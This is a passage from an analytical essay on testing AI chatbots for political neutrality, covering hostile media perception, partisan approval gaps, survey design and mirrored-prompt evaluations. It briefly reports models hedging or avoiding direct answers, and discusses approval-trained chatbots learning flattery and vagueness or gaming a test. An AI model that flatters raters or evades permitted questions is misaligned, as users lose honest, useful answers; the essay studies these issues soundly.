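Asking neutral viewers adds a rating but also an unknown, because neutral viewers may have a shift of their own. In this study, neutral viewers as a group rated the coverage −1.2, but the better-informed ones rated it around −0.2, midway between the two partisan groups. The partisans would be about equally hostile if the better-informed viewers were right, but not if the neutral group as a whole was.

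The UPS study is easier to interpret because the researchers wrote the article to be balanced. If they succeeded, the Teamsters' shift was 1.1 points and the managers' was 1.2, on a scale from −5 to 5. But the students who sided with neither party saw the article as leaning 0.4 points towards the Teamsters. If those students were right, the Teamsters' shift was 1.5, nearly twice the managers' 0.8. Whether the two groups were about equally hostile therefore depends on a small difference in how balanced the article was.

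### From perceived slant to approval

Approval adds more unknowns. Suppose that each side has a baseline trust, *tA* or *tB*, which is the approval it would give to an answer in which it perceived no slant. Suppose also that approval rises by *k* for each point of perceived slant towards the rater's side, and falls by *k* for each point away from it. The two approval scores are then

side A: *tA* + *k*(*b* − *hA*)

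side B: *tB* − *k*(*b* + *hB*)

and subtracting the second from the first gives the approval gap:

(*tA* − *tB*) + 2*kb* − *k*(*hA* − *hB*).

Only the middle term depends on the answer. It contains a 2 because slant raises one side's score and lowers the other's. If the two sides have equal trust and equal shifts, the other terms are zero and the gap is 2*kb*. Hostile media perception then lowers both scores by the same amount, so a tester can still find the balanced answer by looking for a gap of zero.

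Equal approval doesn't indicate a balanced answer when the two sides' shifts differ. Suppose *k* is 0.05, both sides have a baseline trust of 0.8, and the shift is 2 points for side A and 1 point for side B. A balanced answer then scores 0.70 with side A and 0.75 with side B, so it looks slanted towards B. The scores are equal, at 0.725, only when the answer leans half a point towards A. A developer who tuned a model for equal approval would therefore favour the side with the larger shift.

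Lower trust has the same effect. If both sides have the same shift but side A's baseline trust is 0.05 lower, the scores again meet at half a point towards side A. In general, the slant at which they meet is

*b* = (*hA* − *hB*)/2 − (*tA* − *tB*)/(2*k*).

An error of half a point on a nine-point scale may be tolerable, but the error could be larger. If the neutral viewers in 1985 were right, the partisans' shifts differed by 2 points, and coverage adjusted until both sides approved of it equally would have leaned one point towards the pro-Arab side.

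The value of 0.05 for *k* is a reasonable guess. Conservatives in PARETO gave approval scores of 0.74 to answers written from their own side and 0.47 to answers written from the other side. The survey did not measure how slanted those answers were, but if they lay three points either side of fair, *k* would average about 0.045.

That average hides a departure from the equations, in which one side gains as much from slant as the other loses. In PARETO, replacing the balanced answer with the conservative one raised conservatives' approval by 0.06 and cut liberals' approval by 0.21. The liberal answer had the same effect with the sides reversed. People apparently penalise a slant against them more than three times as heavily as they reward one in their favour.

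With a curve of that shape, the two sides still approve equally of an answer with zero slant if their shifts and trust are equal, but the size of the gap for a slanted answer now depends on how hostile the raters are. More hostile raters are on the steep part of the curve, where the same slant lowers approval more. Two surveys could therefore find different gaps for the same answer just because one recruited more committed partisans.

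A tester who looked only at the gap would also miss the kind of personalisation the Algorithms+Elections Project found in ChatGPT. If a chatbot moves each answer *d* points towards the person asking, both scores rise by *kd* and the gap does not change. ChatGPT's shift was about a tenth of a point on the AI judges' seven-point scale, which would raise each score by less than 0.01.

### Are conservatives and liberals equally hard to please?

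Older American research suggests that Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to say the news was biased against them. *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias* (Eveland and Shah, 2003) used a national panel surveyed in 1999 and 2000. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Most news media are biased against my views" from 1 to 6. Republican identification predicted agreement more strongly than any other characteristic the researchers examined. On a seven-step scale from very strong Democrat to very strong Republican, being about two steps closer to the Republican end was associated with roughly a third of a point more agreement, after adjusting for strength of partisanship, political involvement and demographics.

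Republicans who often talked with like-minded people saw considerably more bias against their side than Republicans who seldom did. Among Democrats there was almost no such difference. How much people talked about politics made no significant difference to the bias they saw.

Eveland and Shah attribute this to prominent conservatives, who had complained for years about a liberal press and whose complaints became news. The share of Americans who said the media had a liberal bias in their coverage of the presidential election rose from 12% in January 1988 to 43% in November 1996. An earlier study they cite found that changes in the tone of the coverage did not explain the rise, but that news reports about liberal bias had become more common. On this account, Republicans heard the complaint from politicians and commentators and repeated it to each other.

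The statement was about "most news media", so Republicans and Democrats were not judging the same content, and some of the Republicans may have been right. A large real bias is unlikely, though, because a meta-analysis of campaign coverage cited by Eveland and Shah found no favouritism in newspapers, a small liberal bias in television news and a small conservative one in news magazines. The survey also could not rule out reverse causation, in which people who already felt the media were against them sought out like-minded people to talk to.

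*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was nearly identical except for which side it favoured, such as a study of the death penalty with its result reversed, or a welfare policy with the other party's endorsement. Liberals and conservatives favoured the version that suited them to almost the same degree (*r* = .235 and .255, respectively). Within studies, the average difference between the two groups' bias was .009, with a 95% confidence interval from −.020 to .038.

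These results don't contradict Eveland and Shah, because they concern a different part of the equations. When someone on side A rates a friendly text and a matching unfriendly one, the hostile shift lowers both ratings equally, so it cancels out when the ratings are compared, as does baseline trust. Only *k*, the sensitivity to slant, remains. Ditto and colleagues therefore provide good grounds for using the same *k* for both sides, but either side could still have the larger hostile shift.

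The similarity between liberals and conservatives is also an average over many topics. In a 2011 experiment on health care policy, conservatives showed far more bias than liberals (.449 against .106). In one of the gun control experiments, liberals favoured the evidence that suited them (.270), while conservatives favoured the evidence that didn't suit them (−.248). A tester judging answers about gun control therefore can't rely on the average to assume that the two sides are similarly biased on that issue.

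Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the researchers behind these experiments had chosen their topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto et al. (2019) point out that researchers who weren't comparing the two sides had little motive to favour either result, and that the topics included abortion, immigration, taxes and global warming. But they agree that their analysis does not settle the question and that the size of the bias probably varies with the topic and the period, which matters more for a neutrality test than who won the argument.

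There is little evidence about AI itself. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more suspicious than Democrats without a warning, but a short warning brought Democrats to a similar level. This fits with the idea that people learn this suspicion from what they hear, and Democrats have begun to hear more reasons for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention political donations by AI companies and their executives, and a "QuitGPT" campaign among left-wing organisers. The longer warning also slightly reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots. A single news story could therefore both increase a group's hostile shift and lower its baseline trust, and the group's approval scores would not show how much each had affected them.

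Polls about AI in general show no consistent Republican distrust:

- In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.
- By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.
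- The Washington Times (2026) cites an Axios-Harris poll in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers or wages.
- In October 2026, Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans as a whole, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

None of these poll questions measures trust in a chatbot's political answers. Someone can fear for their job and think that ChatGPT explains gun control fairly. Still, if the polls are any guide, Republicans may have the larger hostile shift and Democrats the lower baseline trust. Those differences would move the point of equal approval in opposite directions and might cancel out. A tester who corrected for each side's trust would also have to measure it repeatedly, because opinion changes quickly. Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed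 AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026. A month later, the figures were 46% and 45%.

### What the ratings can still establish

Ratings of slant can show which way an answer leans if both sides agree on the direction. If neither side overestimates how much an answer favours it, side A's rating is the lowest the slant toward A can be, and side B's is the highest. In the Beirut study those limits were −2.1 and 1.7, so the slant could have been in either direction. But in the later slant survey that Hall reported, both parties saw three of the models as left-leaning. Hostile media perception would have led Democrats to see those answers as less favourable to their side than they were, so the real slant should be at least as large as Democrats said.

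This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, people with mild preferences sometimes think a neutral text favors their side, and Democrats who did so would report a left-leaning slant that wasn't there. Second, people in both parties may have heard that AI leans left and rated the answers accordingly, in which case their agreement would partly reflect AI's reputation.

PARETO's only statement about bias was "This AI response is biased against my view", so participants could not report a slant in their own favour. A liberal who noticed that an answer favoured liberals would have to disagree with the statement, and so would a liberal who thought the answer was fair.

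A tester can also use PARETO's balanced answer as a baseline. Its approval gap was −0.01, compared with −0.12 for GPT-5.4's default answer, a difference of −0.11. Both types of answer came from the same AI model, addressed the same questions and went to randomly chosen participants from the same pool. If each side's trust and hostile shift were the same for both answers, they cancel out and only the difference in slant remains. With *k* at 0.05, a difference of −0.11 would mean that the default answer leaned 1.1 points further towards liberals than the balanced one. The difference is −0.09 for Llama, −0.06 for Gemini, −0.05 for Claude and zero for Grok.

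Reading −0.11 as the default answer's own slant also requires assuming that the balanced answer really was balanced. GPT-5.4 wrote that answer too, and may have chosen better arguments for one side. If the balanced answer leaned half a point towards liberals, the default answer leaned 1.6 points rather than 1.1. The balanced answer's tiny gap can't rule this out. Stray and colleagues note that equal approval was not guaranteed, since one side might have distrusted AI more or found the arguments for its own position weak. But those two problems could have affected opposite sides and cancelled out.

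The assumption of equal hostile shifts is also doubtful. A conservative who sees a whole paragraph making the conservative case may relax and read the rest more generously than he would read a default answer. If the balanced format reduced conservatives' hostile shift by one point more than liberals', that alone would account for 0.05 of the 0.11.

The baseline is also too imprecise for a single issue. The subtraction combines four averages, each with a margin of error of around 0.06, so the result has a margin of about 0.12, larger than the effect it is supposed to detect.

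Participants' comments offer a little direct evidence about baseline trust. Among participants who disliked an answer, 13% of comments on default answers and 16% of comments on balanced answers expressed a general distrust of AI. Some low ratings therefore had little to do with the text. These figures combine conservatives and liberals, so they don't show which group distrusted AI more. The survey's question about trust doesn't show this either, because participants had already read the answer, and any slant in it could have affected their opinion of the AI.

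### Why equal complaints don't prove balance

Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that coverage is neutral, though editors sometimes cite them in its defence. In the equations, two sides perceive equal hostility when *b* = (*hA* − *hB*)/2, which is zero only if their hostile shifts are equal. The complaints in the Beirut study were nearly equal, at 2.1 and 1.7 points, but they would be consistent with coverage that leaned more than a point against Israel.

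The number of complaints is a worse guide than their strength. Suppose side A has 1,000 active campaigners and side B has 100, and one in ten on each side complain about a balanced answer. The developer receives 100 complaints from side A and 10 from side B. To make the numbers equal, it would have to slant the answer towards the side with more campaigners.

Complaints from opposite sides may also have a cause unrelated to politics. Mayer (2019), in *Your Survey is Biased*, surveyed local officials in Colorado and Utah about energy and economic development, and ended by asking whether the survey was biased. Of the 300 who completed it, 4.5% said it definitely was and 31.9% said it probably was. Being a Republican had almost no correlation with the answer (0.037).

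Sixty-eight of the officials who saw bias explained why. Some said that the survey was politically biased, including one who wrote that "universities are run by leftists", and five thought it favoured fossil fuel interests. But the most common complaint, made by 40%, was about the format, for instance that the options were incomplete or that they couldn't explain their views. An editor could still have cited the accusations of leftist and pro-fossil-fuel bias as proof that the survey was balanced.

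### When raters know that their ratings count

The discussion so far has assumed that raters are sincere. But partisans sometimes complain of bias to win better treatment, as Vallone and colleagues noted. They thought this motive did not fully explain such complaints, and their experiment did not test for it. Raters in a neutrality test have the same motive if the developer will change the answers to suit them.

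Suppose a balanced answer would get an honest score of 0.70 from both sides, but side A's raters mark it down by 0.10. With *k* at 0.05, a developer who wants equal scores has to move the answer a full point towards side A. Side A's honest approval then rises to 0.75, which its raters report as 0.65, and side B's falls to 0.65. Side B's raters can undo this by also marking the answer down by 0.10. The developer then moves the answer back to the middle and both sides report 0.60, the same scores that two sincere but more hostile groups would have given.

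PARETO's participants had little reason to do this. The consent form said that the researchers would use their ratings to estimate approval of different AI answers, and that the study might help to build AI for people across the political spectrum. It did not say that any company would change its product as a result. Each side also had about 90 raters for each issue and type of answer, so one person who dropped a rating from 0.75 to 0 would have lowered their side's average by less than 0.01.

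Stray and colleagues are more hopeful about partisan raters. They expect each side to object to weak arguments for its own position and misleading arguments for the other, and they cite a study in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking. But an exaggerated fact-check can be tested against the facts, and there is no similar way to tell whether a rater is pretending to disapprove of an answer about abortion.

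The temptation is strongest where people can organise and their complaints can lead a vendor to lose its contract, as with the federal government's new reporting channels. A determined group of employees would have far more influence there than 90 strangers in a paid survey.

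## Does equal approval show that an answer is fair or accurate?

Suppose raters had no hostile shift, so they saw an answer's slant accurately, and both sides trusted AI equally. If both sides then gave an answer the same approval score, a tester could conclude that it favoured neither side. But the answer might still contain a false claim that nobody noticed, or leave out the evidence that readers most needed.

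### Facts that neither side wants to read

Suppose residents ask a chatbot about closing Mill Street, and it could mention both the fall in asthma admissions and the shopkeepers' losses. Each figure that residents welcome raises their approval of the answer by 0.02, and each unwelcome figure lowers it by 0.07, the same ratio as for slant in PARETO. Including both figures then lowers each side's approval by 0.05. An answer with neither figure is better by the standard of maximum equal approval, although residents would learn less from it.

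In practice, people may be more tolerant than this. Both sides mostly approved of PARETO's balanced answers, even though these included their opponents' arguments. But GPT-5.4 chose those arguments and may have left out the ones each side would most dislike.

Errors that both sides share are even harder to catch. If supporters and opponents all believe that 20,000 cars a day use Mill Street, and the true figure is 8,000, nobody will mark down an answer that repeats the mistake.

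Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, and they tested only policy questions that depend on values. They suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to believe and how to interpret them. They also hope that opposing raters will check each other's claims. If an answer makes a misleading case for closing the street, opponents should rate it lower, and the developer would have to remove the misleading part to equalize the scores. They say this is still an empirical question.

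### Do opposing partisans catch each other's errors?

The best evidence for this hope comes from crowdsourced fact-checking. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* (2024), Martel, Allen and colleagues showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading. The page had 30 false political headlines, 30 true political headlines and 20 about entertainment. The researchers scored each person's political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, strength of opinion and political knowledge.

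The more motivated half of the participants wrote 10,259 flags, nearly twice as many as the other half. They were more biased, because a larger share of their flags went to stories that favoured the other party. But they were also more accurate, with 77% of their flags going to false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the less motivated half and 37.5% for someone flagging at random. Greater knowledge could have explained this, but the researchers found much the same pattern when they looked at dislike of the other party and strength of opinion separately.

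In a study of Community Notes, the programme in which users of X (then Twitter) write notes on misleading posts, two fact-checkers assessed 461 posts that users had flagged in the first half of 2021. They agreed with 79% of the flags, and the figure was almost identical for more and less politically extreme users. About 67% of the flags were on false posts that favoured the other side, and 12% were on false posts that favoured the user's own side. Because users mostly caught their opponents' errors, an approval-based test would need raters from both sides. The 2025 version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users also gave high-quality ratings without harming the system's overall results.

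This only partly supports the hope of Stray and colleagues. Martel and colleagues asked people to look for falsehoods, whereas an approval question doesn't mention accuracy. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, also asked directly about accuracy, and found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. Ordinary people can evidently judge accuracy when asked to, but that doesn't mean they will lower their approval of an answer they like because one statistic looks doubtful.

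An omission is also harder to notice than a false headline, and the two sides may not be equally good at catching each other's errors. In both studies by Martel and colleagues, Republicans' flags were less accurate than Democrats', at least by the fact-checkers' standards. In an approval test, a mistaken objection lowers the score as much as a correct one, so a developer aiming for equal scores would have to accommodate both.

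X now shows a Community Note publicly only if users with different viewpoints rate it as helpful, so a correct note can stay hidden because one side dislikes it. Martel and colleagues report the concern that this rule may severely restrict how many fact-checks the public sees. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a proposal to give more weight to raters who have proved reliable than to raters who agree with others. That could work for factual claims, but there is no set of correct answers for measuring a rater's reliability on a question such as abortion.

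### Who counts as a side?

A test of equal approval requires someone to choose which groups to compare. In PARETO, the two sides on abortion were people who thought it should be legal in all or most cases and people who thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. An answer could get equal approval by pleasing the people on each side who chose "most", even if everyone who wanted a total ban or no restrictions rejected it.

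Stray and colleagues argue that a position deserves a place when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is. They suggest a statistical method that sorts a population into a chosen number of groups, *k*, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With this method, the tester doesn't have to judge the ideas.

The guarantee is weak when *k* is small. Stray thought a tester might only be able to consider three to five groups. Three groups would protect only views held by at least 33% of people, and five would lower that threshold to 20%. Sanger (2015), a co-founder of Wikipedia, gives the example of the roughly 9% of Americans who thought the measles vaccine was unsafe. Guaranteeing them a place would take 12 groups. If they got one, their approval would count as much as any larger group's. A small change in opinion, or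 in *k*, could therefore take the people who hold a view from having no say to having an equal say.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which partly inspired maximum equal approval, gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public. A belief that many people hold but few reliable sources support therefore gets little space on Wikipedia, though it could get equal weight under Stray's proposal.

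In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger objects that Wikipedia takes sides when it chooses its sources, because people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable. He prefers the policy's 2002 wording, which called for fair representation of "all sides of a dispute", though he accepts that no encyclopedia can include every view. An approval test avoids ranking sources, but the tester must still decide whose approval to count. In his 2015 essay, Sanger points out that an American article on gun control can be even-handed by American standards but look extremely biased to a British reader, who may find the idea of "gun rights" absurd.

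Even Stray doesn't rely on numbers alone. He suggests that a chatbot could normally ignore the idea that the earth is flat, but should include the best arguments for it when the user believes it, hoping that the arguments for a round earth will prove more convincing. He also warns that someone could make a fringe view look popular by planting material in a model's training data. Stray and colleagues would exclude some views however popular they are, such as incitement to imminent violence. These exceptions are sensible, but approval scores can't show which exceptions to make.

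### Does equal treatment favour the powerful?

Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality between them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that taking no position favours the stronger side. For example, cars will keep using Mill Street unless the council acts, so an answer that leaves everyone undecided helps the people who want no change.

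Stray and colleagues give three replies. One is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority as much influence over the answer as the majority. Many ethnic and religious minorities do have less power, but small groups can also be powerful. If the question is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, equal approval could give a small, influential group of opponents as much weight as a much larger group of supporters.

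They also reply that neutrality is meant to keep everyone using the same source of information. If a chatbot openly favoured the weaker side, the stronger side would probably stop using it. This is their best reply, but it only supports the claim that equal approval is useful, not that it is fair. A group that has been treated unfairly could reasonably ask why it should make sacrifices to keep its opponents using the chatbot.

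Finally, the researchers point out that people often disagree about which side has more power, so a tester who tried to correct for power would have to settle that dispute first. This is a good reason to start by giving each side's approval equal weight when power is unclear. It is less persuasive when the imbalance is obvious, and they accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be right.

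### What would a model learn from approval scores?

Approval scores could also become a training target. Stray suggests building a model that predicts how each side would rate an answer, then using its predictions to tune a chatbot. Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, using predictions of which answer a person would prefer. A chatbot trained on approval scores could learn whatever raises the score, including vagueness and flattery.

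Some evidence supports the concern about vagueness. Westwood and colleagues tested a neutrality instruction that made answers seem less slanted but also added ambivalent words to them. Training that rewarded low slant ratings would reinforce those words even if they were not what lowered the ratings.

Raters do object somewhat to vagueness. Some of PARETO's participants complained about generic or boilerplate talking points, and one praised a Grok answer on gun control for stating its position immediately "without trying to sugar-coat it". People who liked the balanced answers were less likely to praise clarity than people who liked the default answers. Yet the balanced answers did best on most issues, so any loss of clarity did not hurt them much.

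People tend to think a chatbot that agrees with them is unbiased, but flattering one side is a poor strategy when both sides rate the same answer, because the other side will mark it down. A chatbot could still flatter everyone by saying that thoughtful people disagree, which gives neither side a reason to object. Every balanced answer in PARETO ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, so the survey can't show how much of the approval came from that ending.

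Hedging can also spread to questions where a developer would want a firm answer. Fisher and colleagues asked several now-old models questions about universal human rights, which they thought the models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave a range of viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, but it also classified the answers, including its own. The researchers suspected that Claude's safety training had made it cautious, so this result is not evidence about training for approval. Stray and colleagues collected ratings of finished answers but did not train a chatbot on them, so it is unclear how serious the problem would be with such training.

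### Does it matter that full neutrality is impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI can be completely neutral. They say that the idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance, and that a moderate view is a political position like any other. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict an answer's effects, so neither intentions nor effects can prove that a model is neutral. There are also technical obstacles. Models are trained on biased human writing. Their wording is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

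Several of these arguments barely weaken approval tests, because a tester who compares approval scores doesn't have to treat the political centre as neutral or know what the developer intended. The point about randomness is more serious. In PARETO, each model gave only one default answer to each question, so the scores apply to those particular answers, and the model might answer differently next time. The point about values also applies, because a person who thinks the opposing view deserves no hearing won't consider an answer neutral just because it includes both views.

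But Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, treat neutrality as a matter of degree. They describe eight ways for developers to approximate it, such as refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views, and treating every user alike. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by most of the same researchers, calls for more evaluations of these approximations. In his 2015 essay, Sanger also accepts that perfect neutrality is probably out of reach, but argues that people can recognise neutrality that is "good enough". At the end of a philosophy of religion course he taught, he asked his students to guess his view. About a third thought he believed in God, a third thought he did not, and a third thought he was agnostic.

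The impossibility argument therefore counts against treating an approval test as a certificate of neutrality, but not against running the test. If neutrality comes in degrees, a tester can still find that one answer is more neutral than another on a stated measure. Fisher and colleagues would rather give users a "political nutrition label" than have models compete on a benchmark. The label would describe a model's leanings on different kinds of issue and possible sources of bias, such as its training data and the people who gave feedback on its answers. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages, since a model's biases may vary between them.

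## Which test designs reduce the problem?

An approval gap can come from slant in the answer, from one side having a stronger hostile media perception than the other, or from one side trusting AI less. Asking more people the same question won't separate these causes. A better design changes the test so that one of them cancels out or can be measured.

### Reference answers of known slant

Survey researchers often need to compare people who use the same scale differently. One solution is to have everyone also rate a few standard descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. If one group rates all the descriptions more harshly, the researchers can allow for that when they interpret its other ratings.

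In a neutrality test, the vignettes would be reference answers whose slant the tester already knows. Suppose a chatbot has answered a question about closing Mill Street to cars, and people rate the answer on a bias scale where 9 means strongly biased in favour of closure. The tester writes two reference answers, one balanced and one that leans two points towards closure, and the same people rate all three texts.

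| | Balanced reference | Pro-closure reference | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of closure | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Opponents of closure | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Both groups place the chatbot's answer halfway between the references, so it leans one point towards closure. Without the references, a tester might have averaged the groups' ratings of 4.5 and 6.5 and concluded that it leaned only half a point. That would be wrong because the groups' hostile shifts are unequal. Their ratings of the balanced reference show a shift of 1.5 points for supporters and 0.5 for opponents.

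This method assumes that each group's hostile shift is the same for the references as for the chatbot's answer. The ratings can partly test this assumption, because if it holds, both groups should place the answer at the same point relative to the references. The tester must also know the slant of the references. They can be written with a fixed mix of arguments, such as four for closure and two against, but the arguments may not be equally strong. The method shows only which reference an answer resembles.

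The same calculation works with approval scores, where it also removes the effect of baseline trust. PARETO's balanced answer and two one-sided answers can serve as the references. In the table below, 0 means that a group gave a model's default answers the same approval as the balanced ones, 1 the same as the liberal ones, and −1 the same as the conservative ones.

| Default answers | Placed by conservatives | Placed by liberals |
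|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Gemini | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Grok | 0.38 | −0.38 |

The two sides nearly agree on where Claude's answers fall and roughly agree on GPT's, which supports the view that both models' answers lean somewhat left. The liberals' placements are imprecise because their approval of the liberal and balanced answers differed by only 0.06, so an error of 0.01 moves a placement by about 0.17.

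The two groups placed Grok's answers on opposite sides of the balanced one. Part of the drop in approval may have come from Grok leaning left on some issues and right on others, since a hostile slant lowers approval more than a friendly one raises it. But for this to explain the whole drop, Grok's answers would have to be slightly more slanted than GPT-5.4's deliberately one-sided answers. More likely, both groups also disliked something else about Grok's answers, such as their style or quality.

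### Changing the name, the audience and the raters

A tester can measure the effect of a model's name by randomly assigning people to rate the same answer with or without the name shown. If conservatives' approval is 0.70 without the name and 0.62 with it, while liberals' approval is 0.70 either way, the name created the 0.08 gap between the two groups, since the text was the same. This assumes that people who aren't shown the name don't guess the model, and that those who are shown it believe the label. Approval ratings alone also can't show whether the name lowered conservatives' trust or made them see more slant, so the tester should ask about slant as well.

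*Do You Think It's Biased?* (Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the news aggregator AllSides uses blind rating. AllSides asks readers from across the political spectrum to rate articles without knowing the source, then adjusts the results to reflect the country's political make-up. It combines this survey with other methods, including reviews by its own editors.

Testers can use the same design for perceived reach by telling some raters that the answer is for one person and others that it goes to millions. On each side, the difference between the two groups' ratings estimates how much of the hostile shift comes from concern about the audience.

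These comparisons need many raters. PARETO had about 90 per side for each issue and type of answer. If half of them saw the model's name and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated effect of the name on one side's ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.12 for a single issue. Averaging over 20 issues would reduce the margin to about 0.03, small enough to detect a drop of 0.08.

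Testers can report results separately for more and less involved people to show how the hostile shift grows with commitment. If approval falls by the same amount on both sides as involvement rises, hostile media perception is a likely cause. If it falls on only one side, the answer may be slanted or that side may be more hostile. The comparison assumes that the two groups differ only in involvement, but more involved people often know more and may notice real omissions. The tester should ask separately how important the issue is to people and how strongly they identify with their group, preferably some weeks before the test.

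A panel of uncommitted raters could establish whether an answer is neutral if the raters had no hostile shift of their own, but the results for neutral students in the Beirut study cast doubt on that assumption. The panel is more useful for checking the reference answers, because its members can judge which of two answers favours closure more without deciding where the fair midpoint is.

### Why a good blind score may not carry over to a product

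PARETO's raters judged an unnamed AI's answer to someone else's question, in private and with nothing at stake. Hostile media perception should be weakest in these conditions. That helps in judging the text, because less of the score comes from the raters' hostility. For the same reason, a good score is weak evidence of how committed partisans will receive a product with a famous name and millions of users.

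Stray and colleagues suggest that a neutral AI could be commercially viable, because people who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the AI in future. But someone who would use an unnamed AI might refuse to use ChatGPT or Grok.

A tester can measure part of this problem by recruiting highly involved people, showing them the model's name and telling them that the answer reaches millions. The result still wouldn't be a forecast of how real users will react, because they choose to ask the chatbot a question, which may make them more tolerant, and because the company's reputation can change.

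### Which question should raters answer?

Spinde and colleagues collected 824 questions that earlier studies had used to measure perceptions of media bias and condensed them to 48. They then had 663 Americans each read one of 190 news articles and answer all 48. For each question, they calculated what percentage of the variation in answers came from differences between articles rather than between readers. A high percentage means people who read the same article tended to give similar answers.

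| Question or scale | Variation due to the article |
|---|---|
| The author strongly opposes or supports the topic | 48% |
| Strongly biased against or towards the topic | 33% |
| "This article is biased" | 22% |
| Unfair or fair | 14% |
| Whether it includes different points of view | 12% |
| "I would recommend this article to others" | 11% |
| How much it would influence another person's view | 2% |

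Readers agreed most about which side an article supported, less about whether it was biased, and hardly at all about its influence. Agreement would probably be lower for AI answers designed to be balanced, because the researchers deliberately included some extreme articles. They also didn't sort readers by their position on each issue, and people can agree and still be wrong. But the results suggest that when readers are asked which side a text supports, their answers depend more on the text and less on their own views than when they are asked a general question about bias.

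Asking "Which side does this answer support, and how strongly?" probably measures slant better than asking "Is it biased?" The scale should run in both directions so that people can report a slant in their own favour.

Asking raters "Does it include your view?" is meant to detect omissions, but an answer that contains only the rater's view would pass. Raters should also say whether the answer includes the other side's view. Even that question doesn't seem purely factual, since readers agreed little about whether articles included different points of view.

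Asking "Do you approve?" measures whether people accept an answer, which matters to a developer, but gives little information about why. The wording also affects how high the scores are. In PARETO, people agreed most readily that an answer was fair or summarised the issue well, and least readily that they could trust the AI, with approval in between. A company could therefore improve its result just by asking about fairness instead of trust. If possible, different people should answer the different questions, so that one person's general impression of an answer doesn't affect every rating.

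Results also depend on whether people see one text at a time or two side by side. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet. Republicans who saw only one version of each headline did not rate the softened ones as less biased than the originals by a statistically significant margin. A separate group of 100 Republican or conservative raters saw both versions together and rated the softened headlines as less biased, scoring them 59.4 for anti-conservative bias on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 63.1 for the originals.

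The slant survey that Polarization Research Lab reported also showed participants answers in pairs, which may have helped them detect small differences. But chatbot users normally see one answer, so a slant they would notice only in a direct comparison may not affect how they receive that answer.

### Mirrored requests

Other tests examine the content without asking partisans what they think of it. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic introduced an automated test that compares a model's responses to requests from opposite sides. A tester might ask for one essay arguing that Mill Street should close and another arguing that it should stay open. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and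 quality of analysis".

eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A language model grades each pair of responses on whether they are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives, and whether either is a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on the first measure, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. In a later update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

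A mirrored test doesn't depend on raters' trust or their hostile shifts, but it assumes that a neutral model would treat the two requests alike and that the grader can tell whether the model has done so. According to the documentation for Anthropic's published code, the grader gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, and the company uses a threshold of 0.5 to count the pair as a pass or a fail. A narrow pass therefore counts as much as a clear one in the final percentage. Readers also can't tell from a score of 95% whether the failures favoured both sides equally or all favoured the same side.

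When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, the correlations with the Claude graders' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across the three measures. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one response was neutral in tone but said only that the issue was complex, or because one side got a more persuasive answer. The two graders had the same instructions, so "even-handed" evidently needs a more exact definition.

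Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". A chatbot that helps equally with two one-sided essays may still give an unbalanced reply to a neutral question. The prompts can also reveal which side the user favours, so a chatbot that flattered both sides equally might pass the test.

### Rubrics and coverage

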